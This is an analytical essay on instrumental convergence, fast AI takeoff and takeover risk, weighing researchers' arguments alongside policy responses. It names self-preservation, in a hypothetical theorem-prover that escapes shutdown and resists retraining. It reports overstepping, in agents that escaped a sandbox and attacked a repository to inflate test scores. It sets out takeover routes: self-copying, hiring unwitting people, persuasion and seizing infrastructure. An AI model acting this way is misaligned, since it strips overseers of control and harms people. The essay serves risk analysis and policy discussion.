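U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The agent picks whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total. Suppose it doesn't care about region 1, so U₁ is the same whatever happens there. Suppose also that it could do something in that region that eventually returns at least the resources it uses, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch". Their example is solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them.

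Suppose two strategies are identical except that the first leaves region 1 alone and the second adds the cheap lunch. The second uses only resources that the agent had no other plans for, so no other region's score falls, and U₁ doesn't change. The second strategy is therefore at least as good as the first. If the extra resources allow a better result in some other region, the second strategy is strictly better, and the agent will not leave region 1 alone.

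If people live in region 1, the agent's indifference to them is enough to put them in danger. In this model, the agent trades only as long as it gains more from trading than from taking what it wants by force. This weakens the suggestion, made by some writers, that a powerful AI would behave well because cooperation is to its advantage.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems aren't difficult and apply only as far as such simple models fit reality. In the model, the agent compares every feasible strategy and has one fixed utility function, and the regions are independent except through the resources they supply. In reality, people would resist if an AI started to take over the place where they live, and the takeover might no longer yield more resources than it used. Resistance would protect people only while they were strong enough to make the takeover a net loss of resources for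 the AI.

The thesis also depends on what counts as "almost any" goal. If someone picked an AI's preferences at random from everything a mind could want, the AI would be as likely to want to be switched off as to want to stay on. The thesis is more convincing for the goals developers have reason to give a useful AI, since most of those involve getting something done.

### A machine that only proves theorems

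Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. A more modest example shows where each subgoal comes from. Suppose a system's only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible, and it plans years ahead and can do anything possible from a computer with an internet connection. It proves 100 theorems a day, and its operators intend to switch it off after 30 days. If it only proves theorems until then, it will prove 3,000.

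A superintelligence asked to prove as many theorems as possible in 30 days would try to get more computing power. If it could prove 100 theorems a day with the chips it started with, it would prove 3,000 in that time. If it instead spent the first day getting ten times as many chips, and its output rose in proportion, it would prove 29,000 in the remaining 29 days.

It would also try to avoid being shut down. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of escaping the shutdown and running for ten more years, and its operators will switch it off immediately if the attempt fails. Even without extra chips, trying to escape would yield 36,500 theorems on average, twelve times as many as obeying, so it would make the attempt even though it would probably fail.

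If the operators planned to retrain it to design medicines, it would try to prevent that too, since the retrained system would prove no more theorems. With years of work ahead, it could also spend a month improving its methods and soon make up for the lost time. The system wouldn't need to fear death or dislike people to do any of this. But we could still predict little about how it would get the chips. Bostrom stresses that we can predict that a system would pursue such subgoals but not the specific actions it would take, which might even exploit physical phenomena nobody has discovered yet.

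A small change to the task removes most of these subgoals. If only theorems the system proves today count, chips it can't use until next week are worthless. If it has to prove one theorem and then stop, it has little reason to keep itself running afterwards. Bostrom points out that even a system told to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, but only if it had no reason not to. Software can check a formal proof quickly and very reliably, so even a slight preference for stopping would probably be enough to prevent endless rechecking.

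Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects more broadly that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves its programmers defined, so no amount of computing power would make it look for ways to win outside the game. This is right about a program that only searches through chains of proof steps. It can't represent an off switch, so it can't try to disable one. But the post also raises the question of systems with a wider search space, and many AI agents now have one because developers give them a computer to work with.

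Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. Telling the Future, a newsletter about forecasting, mentions that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The model evidently did so without causing a catastrophe. The newsletter also reports that in the Hugging Face hack, hundreds of agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and together attacked a repository of AI software to get better test scores. A high test score is about as innocent a goal as a long list of theorems. The incident shows that an agent needn't be superintelligent to break into other people's computers for an ordinary task, though one incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

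### Would it pursue one goal consistently?

The theorem-prover is dangerous because it works towards the same goal for years. Real AI systems often fail in ways that don't seem to serve any goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether this changes as models become more capable. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times each and split the errors into two parts:

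error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the random part. A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance if its wrong answers are scattered over all the options. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which runs from 0 for perfectly consistent mistakes to 1 for completely inconsistent ones.

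Researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. In one safety test about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample.

The effect of model size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, its individual failures would be hard to predict, and Bostrom's list of subgoals would be a poorer guide to its behaviour.

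This conclusion goes well beyond the experiments. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM argues that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning. Error-incoherence is also measured as variance's share of total error, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has 6 units of bias and 4 of variance, and a larger one has 1 and 2. Error-incoherence rises from 40 to 67 percent, even though the larger model has less of both kinds of error.

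*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. One problem is that models reason longer about harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions, rather than the length of the reasoning, might cause the incoherence. Hägele and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing long and short responses to the same question. The long ones were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate. That is fairly good evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but a wrong answer on a science test is little evidence of what a system would do over several years with a goal of its own.

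Hägele and colleagues also found that models became more consistent when they had more time to think or when the researchers combined several of their answers. A superintelligence could do a great deal of both. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a paper on Omohundro's website, predicts that a system would try to fix any irrationality in itself and would become more rational as it gained resources. The Hot Mess experiments can't test that prediction, because none of the models could redesign themselves. The models also all date from the first half of 2025 and are far behind the systems of late 2026.

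### Limits on any mind

A consistent superintelligence would still face limits on its own predictions. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that prediction errors grow so quickly with time that extra computing power soon stops helping. Weather is the standard example. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

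Political history may be even less predictable. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein illustrate this by asking how the twentieth century would have gone if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. No mind, however intelligent, could have answered that in 1870.

These limits are reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could carry out a flawless plan over many years. It would have to watch what happened and adjust, and it might need to run experiments first. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the same point as Benthall, that new data has to come from the outside world. Collecting it might attract attention. More data also may not help, because, as Benthall notes, even a perfect reasoner can make worse predictions after learning from a biased sample.

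However, a system can control something without being able to predict it far ahead. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't say which way it would fall, but can keep it upright by watching it and making small corrections. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that unstable systems are both hard to predict and easy to influence because a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect. This helps only if the controller can see that moment coming and act in time. It would be more useful for steering a market from minute to minute than for planning the next decade.

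### Does uncertainty weaken the forecast of doom?

People often use unpredictability to argue that nobody can guarantee a superintelligence would be safe, but it also counts against a confident forecast that one would be fatal. Lawfare's review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares lists three open questions that the risk of extinction depends on: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If the three questions were independent, someone who was 80 percent sure of the pessimistic answer to each should be only about 51 percent sure of all three.

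Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies in place of evidence. They have a stake in the matter because they founded an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, but their complaint is largely fair. Nobody can observe how a superintelligence behaves before one exists. The best available substitute is evidence about weaker systems, which is mixed.

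Yudkowsky and Soares give a partial answer in *Instrumental Convergence*, another page on their website, where they compare an AI to a driver. We may not know where a driver is going, but almost every driver has to stop for fuel. They expect an AI with strange goals to need things that people also need, which would make bad outcomes likely across a wide range of goals. The danger would then be easier to predict than the AI's particular goals. But training doesn't pick goals at random. Developers reward helpful behaviour, and nobody knows how much of what they intend ends up in the AI's goals. If most of it does, a calculation based on arbitrary goals will exaggerate the danger.

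An AI's good behaviour now might not predict how it will behave later. Bostrom describes an AI that cooperates with people because that is currently the best way to reach its goal. If it could later reach that goal better without them, its behaviour would change at once, even though its goal had stayed the same.

The uncertainty doesn't justify confidence in either doom or safety. There is still reason for caution, because building a superintelligence that turns on people could be an irreversible mistake. Quirk would not build one whether the chance that it would turn on people was 10, 50 or 90 percent.

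### What developers can forecast about today's models

Developers can forecast some things about a model before they train it. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison quoted a summary of the main result, which is that some coarse but useful measures of a model's ability follow from its size, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. Hägele and colleagues give the usual form of the rule for size:

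loss ∝ N^(−α)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the number of adjustable numbers in it, and α describes how fast loss falls as N grows. If α were 0.1, a model ten times as large would have a loss about 21 percent lower. Developers can estimate α from a few small models and then forecast the loss of a much larger one.

People can't predict from a forecast of the loss whether a model will flatter its users, cheat in tests or break into other computers, because two models with the same loss could differ in all of these. Telling the Future cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. If the companies could reliably predict what their models would do, they would presumably have prevented many of these incidents.

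Developers can also study a model after training it by looking for the internal processes that produce its behaviour, which is known as interpretability. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks fully, which had proved difficult, towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

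Such tools might allow a kind of prediction that the chess argument doesn't rule out. An operator who could read that a system was planning to copy itself wouldn't need to be clever enough to come up with the plan. But a much more capable system might think in ways the tool had never learned to translate, and 18 months is a long time compared with even a moderate takeoff.

METR reached a related conclusion in October 2026, when it reviewed the discussion of misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, less because of safeguards or training. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

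The most dependable prediction about the models of July 2026 was therefore about what they couldn't do. Such predictions stop working during a takeoff, when a system gains the abilities it lacked. People would then have to rely on knowing its goals, which METR thought Anthropic had not established.

### How a short takeoff adds to the uncertainty

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, so people can test their ideas about it and fix their mistakes. After the gap, those ideas have to work the first time. As Quirk recounts, they compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't test in exactly the conditions it will face or bring back for repairs.

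Even with unlimited time, people couldn't predict every action of a better planner or the chaotic events it would react to, and they couldn't safely test what a system does once nobody can stop it.

Much of the remaining uncertainty exists because no one has studied a similar system. Researchers could learn from intermediate systems which goals a training method tends to produce, whether those goals change from one generation to the next, and whether errors become more consistent as systems improve. A 100,000-fold gain in capability is about 17 doublings. If researchers could study the system after each doubling, they would only have to predict the effects of the next one, but if the whole gain came overnight, they would have to extrapolate across all 17 at once.

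This kind of study takes months. Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025 and published it in early 2026, and the METR staff who measured progress inside Anthropic worked there for eleven weeks. Researchers could complete several such projects during a year-long takeoff if the companies gave them access to their strongest models, but a one-day takeoff would allow only tests that people had automated beforehand.

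A slower takeoff would help less if the intermediate systems hid their goals, or if the final one used a new algorithm that worked very differently from theirs. It would also expose people to the intermediate systems for longer. Telling the Future treats the next few years as a more pressing concern, for the moment, than the ultimate fate of humanity, because large numbers of capable agents could do serious damage without being superintelligent. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been more capable, they might have compromised the banking system instead of a software repository.

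## What could happen in the first day, and what would have to be ready?

If a system in a company's data centre became superintelligent at eight o'clock this morning, it would have no property and no authority over anyone, but it would already be running on many chips, with whatever network access its weaker predecessor had the night before. Most people dealing with it would think they were still dealing with that predecessor.

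Bostrom feared that such a system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to override all opposition. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days would leave people hardly any time to deliberate, and that they might notice nothing unusual until they had already lost. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* explains the reasoning, which is that no existing institution could react quickly enough to slow the system down, and nobody could dislodge it once it was far enough ahead in technology and resources.

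In Bostrom's outline of a takeover, the system prepares in secret before it makes any open move, and he doesn't claim that it would rule the world within a day. But people could lose control long before the takeover is complete. Chess players often resign with many pieces still on the board because the game is already lost. Similarly, a system could gain very little power on its first day and still be impossible to switch off by the end of it.

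### 87,000 years of work

If OpenAI's computers can do the work of 20 million researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, they can do about 87,000 years of full-time work in a day. Nearly all of it would have to happen in parallel, though. Patel, in an essay quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, estimates that today's AIs work at about ten times human speed. At that speed, no single line of thought could get further in a day than a person could in ten days. The system could explore millions of ideas at once, but in a day it couldn't finish work that would take one person a year if each step depended on the last.

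Meanwhile, the rest of the world would keep its usual pace:

| Activity | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Copying a one-terabyte model over a fast connection | A quarter of an hour |
| Flying from London to New York | 8 hours |
| Shipping a container from Shanghai to Los Angeles | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Making as many chips of a new design as already exist | About a year |
| Building a chip factory | Years |

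*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* gives two reasons why a superintelligence couldn't gain a decisive advantage in days. First, it would almost certainly need new technology, which requires experiments and prototypes. The materials and people involved limit how fast these can go, and most of the experiments are far too complex for a computer to simulate. Second, the system would need energy, raw materials and factories. Better machines could speed up construction, but older machines would have to build them first. The critique also cites delays from lawyers, permits and lobbying, and estimates that the whole process would take years or even decades.

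Ord argues that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, and that it could still lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage.

The objection is persuasive for plans that depend on new inventions, but a superintelligence might not need new inventions. A general who stages a coup uses the existing army, and he succeeds if enough soldiers follow his orders. The world already has factories, power stations and weapons, and people run many of them through computers. How much a system could do in a day would depend largely on how much it could get others to do for it.

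### Working through others

People who take the fast scenario seriously suggest several ways a system could gain influence without building anything. It could copy itself, so that switching off the original wouldn't stop it. It could work through computer networks, pay people who didn't know who was employing them, or persuade people, possibly including those with the authority to shut it down.

Copying a system takes little time, but where the copies can run depends on the hardware each one needs. Today's strongest models run on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. If a superintelligence needed the same, people would know roughly where to look for copies and could cut the power. But if Byrnes is right that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level mind, copies could run almost anywhere, and nobody could be sure of having found them all. The missing algorithm that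 would allow the fastest takeoff might therefore also make that takeoff the hardest to reverse.

Working through people is slower. A freelancer may accept a job within an hour, but large organisations rarely move much money or equipment on one person's word. Many require a second signature in case someone deceives the first person. They designed these checks to stop human fraudsters, who still get past them fairly often, and nobody knows how well the checks would work against something much cleverer.

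### Would rivals hold it back?

Some people expect competition to prevent any single system from taking over. Prakash Narayanan, who spent almost 20 years in investment banking and private equity, expects recursive self-improvement within a year but puts the chance of AI doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, that AI is a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, so the market will stop any one AI from taking control. The market could be a constraint over several years, though that doesn't justify a probability of zero. It would hardly matter on the first day, because the company would already have bought the chips and wouldn't have to pay for the electricity until later.

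Bostrom thought rivals would matter less in a faster takeoff, because two projects would be unlikely to go through it at the same time. If the second project reached the starting point at a random time in the six months after the first, the chance that it did so within a day of the first would be about 1 in 180. If takeoff lasted a year, the two would overlap for at least six months.

Faster progress also makes a lead of the same length a bigger advantage. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a company three months ahead of its rival has about 1.8 times as much. If both progressed ten times as fast, a company with a three-month lead would have more than 300 times as much. Ord cites this widening gap as one reason recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

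Rivals could still help on the first day without a superintelligence of their own. Together they would probably have far more computing power than the leader, and their weaker systems might help people find and contain the stronger one. That would work only if the weaker systems did what their owners asked and there were enough of them to make up for being less capable. Even if several superintelligences held one another in check, that alone wouldn't protect people, because they might all be indifferent to what happened to us.

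Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, expects people to have many chances to recover. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he argued to Shapira that bad things can happen without causing extinction, and that people can then step in. Shapira objected that he didn't see anyone at the AI companies with a big red button. Korman answered that if OpenAI lost control of a system, another company might raise the alarm and the US president could order a drone strike.

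One recent case gives Korman some support. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026). But a company can learn from a failure only if it has time before a stronger system arrives. In a one-day takeoff, the system that caused the first serious failure could become far more capable before anyone finished investigating what went wrong.

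### Christiano's slower takeover

In the second of his Hinton Lectures, on 10 November 2026, Christiano described how AI might take over. In the kind of takeover he has in mind, even the US president could no more stop the AI systems than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano put the chance of a sustained acceleration of AI progress at about two thirds, up from half two months earlier, though he had little confidence in the data. He also cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems completed around 40 percent of them acceptably, up from less than 2 percent a year earlier.

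Christiano thinks that if the next four years bring as much progress as the period since 2018, there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything, think much faster and pursue their goals relentlessly. They might have advantages in hacking, persuasion, politics, controlling robots and drones, and developing new weapons.

According to BetaKit, he also said people might not shut AI systems down because it would be risky to give up AI while other companies and countries kept using it. People would also have to agree on a shutdown, and the AI systems might disrupt their attempts to coordinate.

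On this account, people give AI much of its power themselves because they can't do without it. Companies need months to let AI agents into their systems, and armies need years to buy robots, so in a one-day takeoff the system would start with only the access that people had already given to earlier AI. Each system that people open to AI before the takeoff is therefore one more that a sudden superintelligence could use on its first day.

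In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) summarises a faster version that Christiano described in his interview with Patel. A swarm of agents gains control of the AI company that runs it and copies itself outside. Billions of superhuman copies then take over infrastructure that depends on the internet, and eventually overthrow the US government. Christiano thought this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, but stressed that the timing was very uncertain. His estimate includes the time needed to develop such capable systems, so we can't infer from it how long the takeover itself would last.

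A key step in this story is that an incident like the Hugging Face hack grows until nobody can reverse it. thezvi finds that plausible but suspects many people don't, and lists ways it might end better: the AI might stop seeking further control once it gets the reward it was pursuing, or assess the risks as too great, or people might notice in time. These possibilities are hard to weigh because Christiano's example is a single incident involving much weaker systems.

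Christiano's estimates have changed quickly. In September, according to Infobae, he gave a 4 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15 percent within three years. In mid-November he told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. The two questions may have differed slightly, but such a change within two months is a reason not to put much weight on any single figure.

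### Who could decide in time?

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to illustrate the problem of having too little time to decide. Had history run ten times as fast, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the decisions, wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

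A 100,000-fold gain in a day would require a 1,800-fold speedup. If history ran that much faster, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would last about ten minutes.

Only some things would speed up, which makes the problem worse. Forethought compares a tenfold acceleration to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At 1,800 times the usual pace, they would be awake for about half a minute a day. AI advisers might help people choose better, but they would still have to understand the advice and decide whether to trust it.

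People can respond within hours when the means already exist. On 11 September 2001, controllers and pilots got about 4,500 aircraft out of US airspace in roughly two and a half hours. Machines can respond faster. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. But a superintelligence might resist, whereas the pilots wanted to land and the trading programs weren't designed to defeat the safeguard.

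Some preparations could therefore work during a one-day takeoff if people had completed them beforehand, while others would need months:

| Preparation | If takeoff lasts a day | If takeoff lasts months |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown of experiments | Could work if engineers have built and tested it | Engineers can also repair and improve it |
| Isolated computer networks | Could help if the system already runs on one | Companies can still move systems onto them |
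| Auditors inside AI companies | Could raise the alarm if they are present and have authority | Can compare successive systems |
| Emergency plans | People can follow a plan they have rehearsed | Governments can revise the plan as they learn |
| Research on AI goals | Too slow, unless AI does it | Researchers can complete some studies |
| Laws and treaties | Only existing ones would count | Governments might agree on new ones |

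Some arrangements can be made only before a takeoff, however long it lasts. Forethought's example is an agreement to share power. Everybody has a reason to sign one before anyone knows who will win, but a winner with a decisive advantage no longer needs to. Forethought also recommends spreading data centres and the supply of chip-making components across democratic countries, making it easier for governments to use advanced AI, and building AI tools that help people make decisions together.

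Christiano's priority is security, and he thinks AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, if a company stopped work because it found its system was dangerous, a rival might steal the system and carry on. Slowing down would then be much harder, because the company would be in a close race with someone who might take fewer precautions. This is a strong reason to improve security early, since a large organisation can't do it in a day.

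### Auditors and speed limits

Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside leading AI companies. The companies would also have to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether they let AI take part in high-stakes research decisions.

Auditors working inside an AI company could learn about a dangerous system before outsiders did, which matters now that companies keep their strongest models internal. But auditors who can only write reports would be of little use in a one-day takeoff. They would need the power to stop an experiment, or a direct line to someone who had it. A study like METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic can inform a government, but it would be too slow to warn anyone during such a takeoff.

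Chan and colleagues also propose monitoring high-stakes experiments and including a way to shut them down, running AI research on isolated networks, and limiting how fast capabilities may grow. They want governments to work out how to verify an international agreement before they need one. They recommend emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological threats, sudden job losses and a loss of control over AI. Chan and his co-authors wrote in a personal capacity, so their employers haven't necessarily endorsed these ideas.

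Of these proposals, a speed limit would lengthen a takeoff most directly. If effective compute could double no more than once a month, progress could still be more than three times as fast as the recent rate, but a 100,000-fold gain would take about 17 months instead of a day.

To enforce the limit, however, regulators would need a reliable measure of capability, and METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method of analysis. A sudden jump could also exceed the limit before anyone had measured it, so companies would probably need to limit the research itself as well as its results. They could restrict the size of experiments, for example, or how much a system may change itself. Ord also mentions such options, including compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability and bans on particular methods of self-improvement.

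Ord proposes that leading AI companies report their generation times, which limit how fast a self-improvement loop can run. He particularly wants figures for pretraining and for the phase of post-training in which models practise on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If generation times fell from months to days, governments would have good reason to act before those times fell to hours.

Long training runs don't fit into a day, so for a one-day takeoff the reports would also have to cover quicker changes, such as those an AI makes to its own scaffold. The reports would help little if a new algorithm caused a single jump, because there might be no earlier rounds to measure.

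### Where have the companies drawn the line?

The largest AI companies have included thresholds for self-improvement in their safety policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its highest level, "Critical", at fully automated AI research. A model reaches this level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes a full generation of model improvement possible in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

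Anthropic's policy in 2025 used two thresholds. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework included a threshold for models that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

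The companies wrote these thresholds expecting months of acceleration. A one-day takeoff would be over before anyone could confirm that a faster pace had lasted several months, so only OpenAI's other test, for a superhuman research scientist, could detect it. Even that test would work only if someone ran it at the right moment, because a system that improved suddenly between two evaluations could cross every threshold at once.

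They are more useful for a slower takeoff, if companies act on them. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is close to Anthropic's higher threshold of 2025, though METR used a different measure and compared the pace with a later period. The companies also judge for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold, and can rewrite their policies. An embedded auditor could make it harder for them to do so quietly.

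### Proposals for a ban

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. In November, the magazine Reason wrote that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine argued that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

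The bill had not become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

A ban on recursive self-improvement has an advantage over a ban on superintelligence because it applies to something companies are doing now. A ban on superintelligence could apply too late if a system went from legal to illegal overnight. But legislators who banned self-improvement would have to decide how much is too much. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, and hardly any programmers at companies like Anthropic work without AI.

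A long ban that ended suddenly could also cause the hard takeoff Christiano warned of, because chips and ideas would have piled up in the meantime. Legislators could reduce this danger by lifting the ban in stages, but they couldn't do much about a foreign laboratory that had ignored it.

### Is this the wrong thing to plan for?

Smith accepts that an intelligence explosion would be a very big deal but doubts that it should dominate debates about AI safety. On Noahpinion in November 2026, he argued that if an explosion is possible, it will happen and people can do little to influence it. He thought halving the speed of AI progress would only delay it, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037.

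To prevent it, people would have to stop AI progress completely, which he considers impossible even if they became frightened enough to slow that progress. He quotes Vinge's 1993 argument that automation gives such large competitive advantages that a country forbidding it only ensures someone else develops it first.

Smith also thinks safety research couldn't keep up with an explosion. Even if understanding of alignment advanced just as suddenly, the superintelligence would be making the advances and choosing its own goals. He isn't sure an explosion would be more dangerous than the progress already under way. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. Steady progress could produce superhuman AI in most fields fairly soon anyway.

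He is right that nobody should plan to work out how to control a superintelligence on the day it appears, but that makes the years beforehand more valuable. If an explosion would otherwise come in 2028, a delay until 2030 would roughly double the time left for securing data centres, testing shutdown systems and negotiating agreements. In his dates, Smith also assumes that a slowdown would only delay the start of the explosion. A speed limit that still held during the explosion would make it last longer, which could matter more than the delay. But it is unclear whether anyone could enforce such a limit, since Vinge's argument about competition applies to it as well.

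Many of the preparations are also worth making if progress stays steady. Better security and emergency plans would help against today's AI-assisted attacks, and auditors could detect problems in systems that improve slowly. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about how soon an explosion might come, told Patel that their disagreement hardly affects what should happen now. Both think the world needs a plan that works either way, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it expects to need a global treaty on superintelligence.
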